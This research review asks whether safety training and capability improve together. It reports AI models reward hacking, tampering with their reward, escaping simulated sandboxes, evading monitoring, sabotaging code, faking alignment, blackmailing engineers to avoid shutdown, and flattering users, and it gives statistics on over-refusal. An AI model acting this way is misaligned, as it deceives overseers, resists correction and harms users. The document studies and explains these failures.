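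By spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. It had also found that some runs were accidentally training on the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide what it is really thinking. In April, it froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. Meanwhile, it rebuilt the underlying software, required every reward and environment to follow an agreed specification, and asked the people responsible for each environment to test and repair it. Every repaired environment had to pass a new review before it could be used in training again.

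Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It returned them to the mix only once they were fixed. The process still missed some flaws, partly because human reviewers dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms.

Anthropic says it has found that environments where a model can cheat, or can succeed only by cheating, are "disproportionately large contributors to misaligned behavior". It suspects that repairing these environments prevented more severe incidents, and that the flaws it missed contributed to the incidents that did occur. Both suspicions are hard to test because the company did not train a second production model without the repairs.

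The post gives no capability scores from before and after the freeze, so it is evidence about misbehaviour but not about whether safety and capability improved together. For the reasons given earlier, repairing broken tasks could well improve capability, while closing loopholes that no model had yet found would probably have little effect on it. The repairs also took staff time and held up new environments for a month, which a capability score would not reflect.

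### What unrepaired environments taught a model

To see what happens without such protections, Anthropic trained a large Opus-class model on 80 real RL environments with known flaws. Models had hacked some of these environments in earlier training runs, and reviewers had found the others hackable.

The resulting model strongly pursued high scores, even by harmful means. Anthropic tested it in simulated scenarios, some based on recent security incidents, where another language model generated the results of every action. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and attack other simulated systems. It would also tamper with its own reward function and give advice on building biological weapons if a grader would reward it for doing so. When safety monitoring blocked it from cheating on a task, it repeatedly tried to get around the monitoring.

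Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model from before this training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree. This is good evidence that the extra training caused the change, but it does not fully separate the effect of the environments' flaws from the effect of the extra training itself. A comparison with a model trained with the same amount of compute in repaired versions of the 80 environments would do so, and would also show whether the repairs improved capability.

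The experiment was also more extreme than ordinary neglect, because all 80 of its environments were flawed, while Anthropic flagged just over a tenth of its production mix. A few flawed environments among many sound ones might have a weaker effect. Anthropic does not claim that cheating in training is the only cause of misbehaviour, even in the incidents it was investigating.

### Inoculation prompting

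Repairing a flawed reward is not always practical. Human raters may prefer flattering answers, so a reward model trained on their judgements will score flattery highly, and new ratings might have the same bias. Tests can check whether a program works but not whether another person could maintain it. Developers have therefore looked for ways to train on a flawed reward without teaching the model to misbehave more generally.

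One remedy for reward hacking is inoculation prompting. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the hack or presents it as acceptable, such as telling the model that its only goal is to pass the tests. The model then trains as usual and earns reward for hacking. The developer removes the instruction after training. If the method works, the model has learned to hack when asked but does not hack under ordinary prompts.

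In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers taught a model about possible hacks and then trained it with RL in real programming environments where those hacks worked. The model learned to hack, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share its developer's aims. When the researchers had it work on the code for their own study, it tried to sabotage the code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehaviour that results from training on something narrow.

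After ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when working as an agent. Preventing reward hacking solved this problem, and more varied safety training helped. Inoculation prompting removed the broader misbehaviour, even though the model still learned to hack.

This is probably because the instruction changes what the model learns about itself from hacking. If nobody has asked for a hack, rewarding one also rewards acting against the developer's wishes, and the model can carry that lesson over to other situations. If the prompt permits the hack, the model is following instructions, so training strengthens the hack without strengthening a general disregard for what people want.

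However, inoculation leaves the faulty reward in place, so there is no reason to expect it to improve capability as fixing the reward might. *Steering RL Training* notes that Anthropic's study did not examine how inoculation affected performance after training.

*Steering RL Training* includes such a test. Some inoculated models rarely hacked once the researchers removed the instruction, while others hacked almost all the time. The prompt that gave the best protection combined an order to pass the tests with a description of the loophole, but it also reduced programming performance the most.

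*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a clearer result on arithmetic puzzles where the model can rewrite the file that checks its answers. Two Qwen models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, hacked nearly 100% of the time during training, when the prompt described the loophole. Hacking almost disappeared once the researchers removed the description. In both studies, prompts that spelled out the loophole gave the best protection. But a developer who can describe a loophole that precisely can often close it, and *Steering RL Training* warns that such specific prompts make the method much less general.

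Reward hacking does not always lead to the broader misbehaviour that inoculation prevents. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to reproduce Anthropic's finding with Olmo 32B, an open model. Some transcripts showed severe misalignment, but the level of misalignment was not consistently high across training runs. The researchers suspect that a model may generalise less from a hack if it has memorised the hack and no longer discusses it in its written reasoning. If so, the benefit of inoculation will vary between training runs, even when the hacking rate is the same.

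### Recontextualisation

With inoculation prompting, the model works under the permissive prompt during training, so it produces many hacks and learns from them. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025), in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, propose using different prompts for producing the answers and for learning from them. To discourage lying, for example, a developer would do the following:

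1. Add "be honest to the user" to the prompt and have the model write its answers.
2. Score the answers with the usual reward, including its flaws.
3. Replace the added instruction with "lie to the user", and train the model on the same answers as if it had written them under this new prompt.

The honest instruction makes lies rarer in the training data. Replacing it with a prompt that encourages lying before the model is trained means that honest answers teach the model to be honest even under such a prompt. If a lie still earns reward, the model learns to lie only when prompted to. The second prompt can also be neutral, as long as it is more permissive than the first.

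The direction of the swap matters. Azarbal and colleagues found that generating training data with prompts that encourage misbehaviour, then removing the encouragement before training, made models misbehave much more. This could produce a reward hacker even when the grader labelled every answer correctly, so a sound reward is not always enough to prevent misbehaviour.

In one experiment, users gave GPT-4.1-mini tasks along with a crude measure of success, such as the number of keywords. For each task, the researchers picked the highest-scoring of 50 answers, and fine-tuned the model on the selected answers. Ordinary training made the model exploit the measures more, while recontextualisation made it exploit them less than before training. Recontextualisation worked better with a general instruction to overfit to the measure than with one describing the specific cheat, so a developer may not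 need to know the exact flaw. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were not consistently lower with recontextualisation than with ordinary training.

Another experiment used short Python problems with three visible tests, one of which was wrong. The reward favoured programs that passed all three, for instance by treating the wrong test as a special case. At the same level of hacking, models trained with recontextualisation generally wrote correct programs more often than models trained in the ordinary way. The reward was the same for both, so the gain must have come from the changed prompts.

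The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B with a lie detector that caught 70% of lies. Undetected lies scored higher than the truth. With recontextualisation, the model deceived less than with ordinary training and scored higher on a corrected reward that gives no credit for undetected lies. Keeping the model closer to its starting point could also prevent deception, but then the model improved less at the task, much as with a higher β in the InstructGPT experiments. The researchers later found that recontextualisation also limited how far the model moved from its starting point in this experiment, which partly confounds the comparison.

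The clearest loss of performance was in following instructions. In a further experiment, Qwen3-8B-Base trained for three rounds on its own best answers, scored by a reward for both quality and flattery. In tests designed to provoke flattery, recontextualisation reduced flattery and left answer quality about the same. The table gives the results on two general tests: IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys precise instructions, and AlpacaEval, which rates the overall quality of its responses.

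| Prompts for writing answers → for training | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Model before these rounds | 60.1 | 23.3 |
| Neutral → neutral (ordinary training) | 57.6 | 31.8 |
| Discourages flattery → neutral | 55.5 | 31.9 |
| Discourages flattery → encourages it | 55.4 | 30.0 |
| Neutral → encourages flattery | 55.5 | 29.3 |

Models trained with recontextualisation scored about 2 points lower on IFEval than models given ordinary training. On AlpacaEval, the difference ranged from 0.1 points higher to 2.5 points lower, depending on the prompts. Every trained version scored higher than the starting model on AlpacaEval and lower on IFEval, but ordinary training accounted for more than half of the IFEval loss.

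This kind of loss makes sense because the method trains a model on answers that don't follow the prompt. In the lie-detector experiment, the model was deceptive in only about 25% of its answers at the start, even though it was always prompted to lie. Training on such answers could teach the model that it need not follow instructions. Azarbal and colleagues also found that recontextualised models were harder to make misbehave on request. That may be welcome in a finished product, but it can hinder a developer who wants a model to search an environment for loopholes.

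Ordinary training did better than recontextualisation when the reward was already good. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training left 4.4% of the model's answers deceptive and gave a corrected reward of 1.90, compared with 6.0% and 1.71 for recontextualisation. Both methods improved on the model before RL.

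## Does training a model to behave well improve its other abilities?

The remedies for reward hacking each target one kind of misbehaviour. A developer can also reward good conduct, such as honesty and caution, across many everyday situations. If good conduct and careful work belong to the same persona, this training might make a model better at science or programming. In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published a direct test of this idea, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*.

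### OpenAI's training on beneficial traits

The researchers chose fifteen traits that cover much more than harmlessness. A model should claim no more than the evidence supports, show its assumptions and uncertainty, and accept correction or shutdown. It should plan for what could go wrong, keep future options open, and respect the rules that make a task legitimate. With people, it should protect the weaker party, apply the same standards to everyone, resist decisions based on prestige, preserve safety and dignity, and handle conflict calmly. The other four traits are close to ordinary competence. The model should notice what the user needs, give short answers with a lot of practical value, take initiative in reversible steps, and explore several options before choosing one.

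A language model then wrote conversations that test these traits in twelve domains: art and music, business, creative writing, education, engineering, games, health, law and ethics, mathematics, AI research, national security, and scientific research. Each conversation had its own marking criteria. In one example, a user has 50 minutes before an important visit and wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots, which would mean updating their firmware while most of them are working. The criteria favour the least risky plan that works, such as updating only a few robots that are charging. The answer must explain how to stop or reverse the update and admit what risk remains. A good engineer would probably give the same advice, so this data rewards skill as well as good conduct.

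Jagadeesh and colleagues trained one model on 95% standard RL data and 5% trait conversations, and compared it with a baseline trained with the same compute on standard data alone. Because the trait conversations replaced some of the standard training, the model could have ended up less capable.

### Effects on behaviour

On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the trait-trained model scored an average of 0.607, compared with 0.406 for the baseline. This was expected because training rewarded those traits directly. A harder test used 53 public and internal evaluations covering deception, reward hacking, safety and health. Researchers had developed these independently of the trait data, although the study's authors had helped build some of the health evaluations. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of these, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points.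 After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 of the improvements were statistically significant. The model was significantly worse on three evaluations, which the paper does not name.

Sixteen of the evaluations used data from real use of OpenAI's products. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, but its average improvement across the 16 was only 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. Part of the difference could be because a model may behave better when it recognises an artificial test. Real conversations may also leave less room for improvement.

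To find out how far good behaviour spreads, the researchers trained another model with 5% of its training data drawn only from health conversations. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, 14 of them significantly, and was significantly worse on one. On programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400. A third model, trained on trait conversations that excluded health and science, still improved on health evaluations. Overlap in subject matter therefore cannot explain all of the improvement in behaviour.

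The evidence on reward hacking is less consistent for the main model. It scored 0.364 on impossible programming tasks when refusals were excluded, compared with 0.145 for the baseline. But in a separate experiment on whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour, the two models misbehaved on such tasks at nearly the same rate, 47.3% and 49.7%.

### Effects on capability

Jagadeesh and colleagues also compared the main model with the baseline on four measures of capability, including GPQA Diamond (the science test mentioned earlier), HMMT (a mathematics competition) and SWE-Bench Pro (a set of realistic software engineering tasks).

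| Test | Baseline | Trait-trained model | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 0.715 | 0.762 | +4.7 (+2.2 to +7.1) |
| HMMT | 0.662 | 0.710 | +4.8 (−1.1 to +10.7) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.234 | 0.305 | +7.1 (+4.8 to +9.4) |
| Instruction following | 0.164 | 0.176 | +1.2 (−3.5 to +5.9) |

Only the gains in science and software engineering are statistically reliable. The mathematics gain is about as large as the science gain, but its interval includes a small loss. The instruction-following result is compatible with a moderate loss or a moderate gain. By the formula given earlier, the alignment tax was −4.7 points on GPQA Diamond and −7.1 on SWE-Bench Pro. This counts as a joint improvement, and extra training cannot explain it because the baseline had the same amount of RL.

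However, chance differences between training runs might explain some of the difference. The study compared one model of each kind, and two models trained on identical data can score a few points apart. The published intervals probably reflect variation between test questions or answers, not between training runs. The researchers claim only that they found no evidence of lost capability.

### Why did capability rise?

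As a control, the researchers trained a model on the same trait conversations but rewarded it for generic helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten evaluations of alignment, health and mental health, while the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven. The better behaviour therefore came from what the reward favoured, not from the conversations alone.

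But the study reports no capability scores for this control, so the cause of the capability gains is not isolated. At least three explanations remain besides chance:

- The conversations may have taught the skills directly, since they include mathematics, engineering and scientific research, and several traits reward competent work.
- The model may have become more careful in general, which would help it on hard questions and long programming tasks.
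- It may have cheated less during the other 95% of its training, and so learned more from the same problems.

Capability scores for the existing controls would help show which explanation is right. If the model rewarded for generic helpfulness also did better at science and programming, the conversations would be the likely cause. If the model trained only on health conversations did better at programming, that would favour one of the other two explanations. Testing the last explanation would require checking how often each model cheated in its standard RL environments.

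In OpenAI's online summary of the study, Jagadeesh and colleagues also mention that the company's models trained with a lot of health data do especially well on held-out evaluations of alignment, safety and benefit. That fits the health-only experiment, but those models may differ in many other ways, and the remark does not cover science or programming scores. The standard training data and many of the evaluations are OpenAI's own, so outside researchers could test the idea on other models but could not repeat the experiment exactly.

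### More refusals

The trait-trained model also refused more often, in 2.7% of representative everyday conversations compared with 1.5% for the baseline. The four capability tests might not show this loss of usefulness.

On a set of alignment evaluations, the trait-trained model refused 23.9% of prompts, compared with 13.2% for the other model. Refusing is sometimes right on these tests, but it can also raise a safety score without better judgement. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared the models only on prompts that neither refused. The trait-trained model did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1.

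Seven of those 20 evaluations test the traits that training rewarded. On the other 13, the average improvement was about 0.06. The score for scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) improved by only 0.002, and the score for deception in the model's written reasoning fell by 0.003. Refusals may account for most of the apparent improvement on those two evaluations. This is hard to settle, because leaving out the refused prompts may also leave out the riskiest ones, where the model's conduct had changed most.

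The study found little sign that the trait-trained model's caution made it harder to direct. Prompting for careful medical guidance raised the average scores of both this model and the baseline on five health and mental health evaluations by about 0.09. Prompting for misleading guidance lowered the baseline's average by 0.251 and the trait-trained model's by 0.119. The trait-trained model also resisted later fine-tuning on bad medical advice better than a model that had not been through RL. That comparison had no matched baseline, so ordinary RL might have had the same effect.

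### Training on documents about well-behaved AI

Developers can also encourage good behaviour much earlier, during pretraining, when a language model first learns by predicting enormous amounts of text. Some of that text describes AI systems that lie or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model copies the AI behaviour described in its training text. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the text about AI. For one model, about 1% of the text consisted of synthetic articles, stories and papers in which AI systems face a serious temptation and behave well.

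The researchers tested the models on short scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned with human wishes and one misaligned. A model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model also trained on the synthetic documents. On scenarios from textbooks, for which the researchers had written no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing most text about AI from the training data was less effective, with rates of 31% on the first set of scenarios and 22% on the textbook set.

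All the models then went through the same chat-assistant training, which included safety examples. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the model trained on the added documents did so 9% of the time. Tice and colleagues then measured capability on seven general benchmarks. The table gives the results as percentages, and its last three columns show models that were given the documents at different stages of training.

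| Benchmark | No added documents | Throughout | Last tenth only | Short extra stage at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 53 | 51 | 47 | 47 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 85 | 74 | 83 | 83 |
| GSM8K (word problems in arithmetic) | 35 | 30 | 37 | 36 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 66 | 55 | 58 | 63 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 62 | 62 | 62 | 61 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 11 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
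| CUTE (spelling and characters) | 33 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| Average | 49 | 45 | 47 | 47 |

The alignment tax therefore averaged about 2 to 4 points, but some losses were larger. Adding documents throughout training lowered scores on both ARC Easy and PIQA by 11 points. PIQA questions have only two options, so a score of 55% is not far above guessing. Adding the documents late in training mostly avoided the loss on ARC Easy but lowered the MMLU score by 6 points.

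Tice and colleagues call the drop in scores minimal and suggest that adding to a carefully tuned dataset may have caused it. The developers of the underlying web text had optimised it for several of these benchmarks, so almost any addition might lower the scores. The researchers had the budget for only one training run per model, so they cannot say how much the scores would vary by chance. Still, the results provide no evidence that training on text about well-behaved AI makes a model more capable.

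Adding the documents late kept most of the safety benefit. In one comparison after chat training, models chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time if the documents had appeared throughout and 15.2% if they appeared only in the short final stage. A developer could therefore train an existing model on the documents without repeating all of pretraining.

These results are less favourable than OpenAI's, but the two methods teach different things. OpenAI's experiment trained a model to answer hard questions and rewarded good answers. The pretraining experiment only trained a model on descriptions of what AI systems do, which may change its conduct without training it in mathematics or science.

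### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

Anthropic has used documents and stories of this kind in developing its Claude models. In fictional scenarios where it could act on its own, Claude 4, like models from other companies, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this behaviour in *Teaching Claude Why* and concluded that a gap in safety training was largely responsible. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations without tools, so when the model worked as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave.

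The first and most obvious fix was to fine-tune Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resists a similar temptation. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour in three kinds of scenario, including blackmail, only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

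A different dataset did equally well with about a twenty-eighth of the text. In its examples, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The advice dataset also gave the best overall result on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. Training on scenarios close to the test had mainly suppressed the symptom. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained that way, still misbehaved more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5.

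The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably. Training on both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

Kutasov and colleagues report no capability benchmarks, so their study is evidence only about conduct. A much smaller dataset might harm capability less, because it replaces less ordinary training, but this would need to be tested. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack rewards in environments that encourage it, so a developer who used the methods would still have to fix those environments.

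### When useful training data carries bad habits

Data meant to teach a skill can also teach an unwanted habit. Selective generalisation is the goal of learning the skill without the habit. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a small Gemma model on greatest common divisor problems. Sometimes the user asked for the answer, and sometimes the user proposed an answer and asked whether it was right. Every proposed answer was correct, so the training data contained no examples of the model disagreeing with the user.

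The training made the model better at mathematics, including a related operation that the data never mentioned. But the model also began to confirm users' mistakes, even on questions it answered correctly when asked directly. It did this most often in mathematics, but also on questions about medicine and capital cities.

The researchers tried to prevent the habit with a small set of examples in which the assistant corrects mistakes about capital cities. They compared seven ways of using such data in this experiment and a second one, in which a Qwen model learned to give harmful medical advice but was supposed to behave well on every other subject. Simply mixing in the good examples did not prevent the unwanted behaviour. Giving them enough weight to prevent it made the models worse at what they were meant to learn from the main dataset.

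A simple penalty worked better than more sophisticated methods. Like the β term in InstructGPT's training, it limits drift from the original model, but it applies only to the good examples. Even so, the researchers found a consistent trade-off between learning the task and behaving well elsewhere. The Gemma results varied considerably between runs, so the exact ranking of methods is uncertain.

This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that a small amount of health data improved conduct in programming. One likely reason is that the Gemma model's main dataset rewarded agreement in response to every request for confirmation, so a few corrections about capital cities had to counteract this. OpenAI's standard RL data probably contained a more varied mix of good and bad lessons. OpenAI also rewarded answers that the model wrote itself, while the selective generalisation experiments trained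 the model on answers from other sources.

In the Gemma experiment, only corrections about greatest common divisors kept the model from confirming wrong proposals on that subject. Including wrong proposals in the mathematics data from the start would fix the root cause. It could also teach the model more mathematics, because the model could no longer agree every time it was asked to confirm an answer.

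## Does curbing flattery and false claims make answers more accurate?

A model that confirms a user's mistake, as the Gemma model did, gets questions wrong that it could have answered correctly, so curbing this flattery should make some answers more accurate. False claims are different because a model often makes them when it doesn't know the answer. A safety fix doesn't usually supply the missing fact, but it can teach the model to say it doesn't know. Whether that counts as an improvement depends on how the test scores "I don't know".

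### How tests score a guess

Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. If it guesses on the other 40, it gets 10 right. The table compares this model with a version that abstains, answering "I don't know" whenever it would have guessed.

| Behaviour | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Plain accuracy | Score if each error costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 |
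| Abstains | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

If the developer measures capability by plain accuracy, teaching the model to abstain lowers its score by 10 points, an alignment tax of 10. If the scoring also deducts a point for each error, the same training raises the score by 20 points, a tax of −20. The model knows the same 60 answers before and after the training, so neither figure reflects a change in its knowledge.

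Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a general rule for when guessing pays. (To hallucinate is to state a plausible falsehood.) Under their scoring, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model has a probability p of being right, then:

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

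= (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so answering scores better than abstaining only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. A penalty of 1 point corresponds to a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%. (For 75% the paper gives a penalty of 2, which doesn't fit its formula.) In the example, guesses are right 25% of the time, so with a penalty of a third of a point, guessing and abstaining would both score 60 points.

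Plain accuracy has a threshold of zero, so any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA, IFEval and SWE-bench. The capability results in earlier sections come partly from these tests or variants of them. A model that has only stopped guessing can therefore appear to have lost capability.

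The same incentive exists in training if the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. More knowledge reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because some facts are too rare to learn. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in a model's pretraining text appear only once, the model will get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong after pretraining. They recommend adding penalties to the main existing benchmarks and stating the threshold in the instructions, so that a model can adjust its caution to the test.

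### What happens when models learn to abstain

OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. On accuracy alone, the older model leads by 2 percentage points. If each correct answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, the newer model leads by 47 points per 100 questions, and any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer puts it ahead. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any particular fix.

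Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison in *TruthRL*, training models with GRPO on one of two rewards. Both rewards gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for an error, but the first gave −1 for saying "I don't know" and the second gave 0. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, both with retrieved documents and from memory alone. Figures are percentages of all questions.

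| Setting | Reward used in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With documents | None (before training) | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| With documents | Right answers only | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| With documents | Abstaining scores 0 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| From memory | None (before training) | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 |
| From memory | Right answers only | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0.0 |
| From memory | Abstaining scores 0 | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 |

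With documents, the second reward more than halved the errors and raised accuracy by 7.8 points over the original model, but training on right answers alone raised it by 11.5 points. Compared with that training, the second reward left accuracy 3.7 points lower with documents and 4.1 points lower from memory. If each error loses a point, the second reward scores well ahead of both alternatives in both settings.

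Averaged over four sets of questions with documents, Llama's accuracy rose from 37.7% for the original model to 44.4%, but Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 38.6% to 37.6%. Errors fell by more than 30 points for both.

The learning signal described earlier helps explain why the models didn't simply abstain on everything. In a group with seven wrong answers and one abstention, the average reward is −7/8, so abstaining gets a signal of +0.875. In a group with five right answers, two wrong ones and an abstention, the average is +3/8, so abstaining gets −0.375. Training therefore encourages abstention mainly on questions the model usually gets wrong. Some loss of accuracy is still likely. An error penalty of 1 point sets the threshold for answering at 50%, so a well-trained model will abstain on questions it would have got right 30% or 40% of the time.

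### Does the model lose knowledge?

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained models by RL with a grader that compared each response with web pages. A response earned 0 if anything in it contradicted the pages and 1 otherwise. A fall in accuracy could mean that a model had forgotten answers or only that it had become more cautious, so they tested the models twice, once allowing them to abstain and once telling them to make their best guess.

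Training made Qwen3-8B more selective about which questions it answered without making it less knowledgeable. On PopQA, the factual recall test, the model answered about 20% of questions correctly and 71% wrongly before training, and abstained on about 8%. After training, it answered about 18% correctly and 27% wrongly, and abstained on 55%. When it could not abstain, its accuracy was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after. On GPQA, right answers fell from about 49% to 44%, wrong answers fell from 50% to 28%, and abstentions rose from about 1% to 28%. Its accuracy when it could not abstain was again almost unchanged.

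The effect on longer answers was similar. The average biography went from 30.0 factual claims to 13.6, but the model mostly dropped false claims, so the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

This reward has a weakness, because "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it always gets the full reward. A penalty on drift from the original model, like the β term in InstructGPT's training, preserves the useful answers. When Chen and colleagues made this penalty too weak, the model learned to write very short, uninformative replies.

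Another reward, based on the percentage of claims that the evidence supported, also reduced errors but made the model less useful in general. The model's AlpacaEval score fell from 54.7 to 42.2, compared with 53.9 when trained with the all-or-nothing reward. The model had learned to raise the percentage by adding safe generalities and true but irrelevant statements, another case of reward hacking.

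The all-or-nothing reward raised the average score on ten capability benchmarks from 61.6 to 62.2 for Qwen3-8B and lowered it from 58.7 to 58.2 for the smaller Qwen3-4B. These benchmarks were not held out, because the researchers stopped training if any score dropped by more than 10%.

Less careful training can reduce accuracy more. According to *KARL* (2026), methods that explicitly reward abstention still make models refuse too often and reduce their overall accuracy. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without severe losses in accuracy, particularly in larger models.

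A model can also give its best answer and state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models this way, combining a reward for correctness with a Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong):

reward = outcome − (stated confidence − outcome)²

Under this reward, if an answer has a probability p of being right, the model does best by stating p as its confidence, and its expected reward is then p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Accuracy and honesty about confidence therefore don't conflict, and Damani and colleagues report that both improved. Because the model states its confidence, users can decide how much confidence is enough, and the model doesn't have to withhold answers that might be right.

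### The GPT-4o episode

Models also give wrong answers that please people. Researchers call this sycophancy, which covers both excessive praise and agreement with mistaken users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. It also changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI also thought the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable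 answers.

The results of tests before release mostly looked good. OpenAI's standard evaluations included mathematics, programming and chat, but none of the release tests tracked sycophancy. People also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. This test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy, because people who enjoy agreement may rate it highly there for the same reason they do in the training data.

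Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm but did not fix the cause. On Monday, the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

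OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block a release over problems of behaviour or personality, even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try certain updates early. It had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would refine its training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy. OpenAI published no comparison of the two versions' accuracy, so evidence on whether less flattery means more correct answers has to come from experiments.

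### When the user disagrees

A common test of sycophancy is to let a model answer a question and then tell it that the answer seems wrong. The model may abandon a right answer, but it may also reconsider a wrong one and correct it. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both effects in four small open models, using multiple-choice questions and the challenge "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The change in accuracy is:

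change = (1 − a) × c − a × k

Here a is the accuracy before the challenge, c is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and k is the share of right answers that it abandons. Qwen3-4B began with 66.0% accuracy on MMLU. When allowed a full reply, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones. The corrections added 14.7 points and the abandoned answers subtracted 9.0, so the challenge raised accuracy by 5.7 points.

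When Lee limited replies to 96 tokens (well under 100 words), the model corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which could be chance. A test that cuts replies short can therefore make pushback look more harmful than it is.

How a developer reduces sycophancy also affects accuracy. If Qwen3-4B kept all its right answers and still made the same corrections, it would reach about 81%. If it never changed an answer, it would stay at 66%, below the 71.7% it reached while sometimes giving in.

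Lee tried to make models hold firm by steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations as it runs. When Qwen3-4B had to answer immediately, steering cut the share of right answers the model abandoned from 6.1% to zero. But it also cut the share of wrong answers the model corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%, and overall accuracy didn't change. Lee also tried a selective version, which steered the model to hold firm when its first answer was probably right and could steer it towards changing its mind otherwise. This raised accuracy by 6.9 points with perfect knowledge of which first answers were right, but by only 0.4 points in the best version that had to predict which were right.

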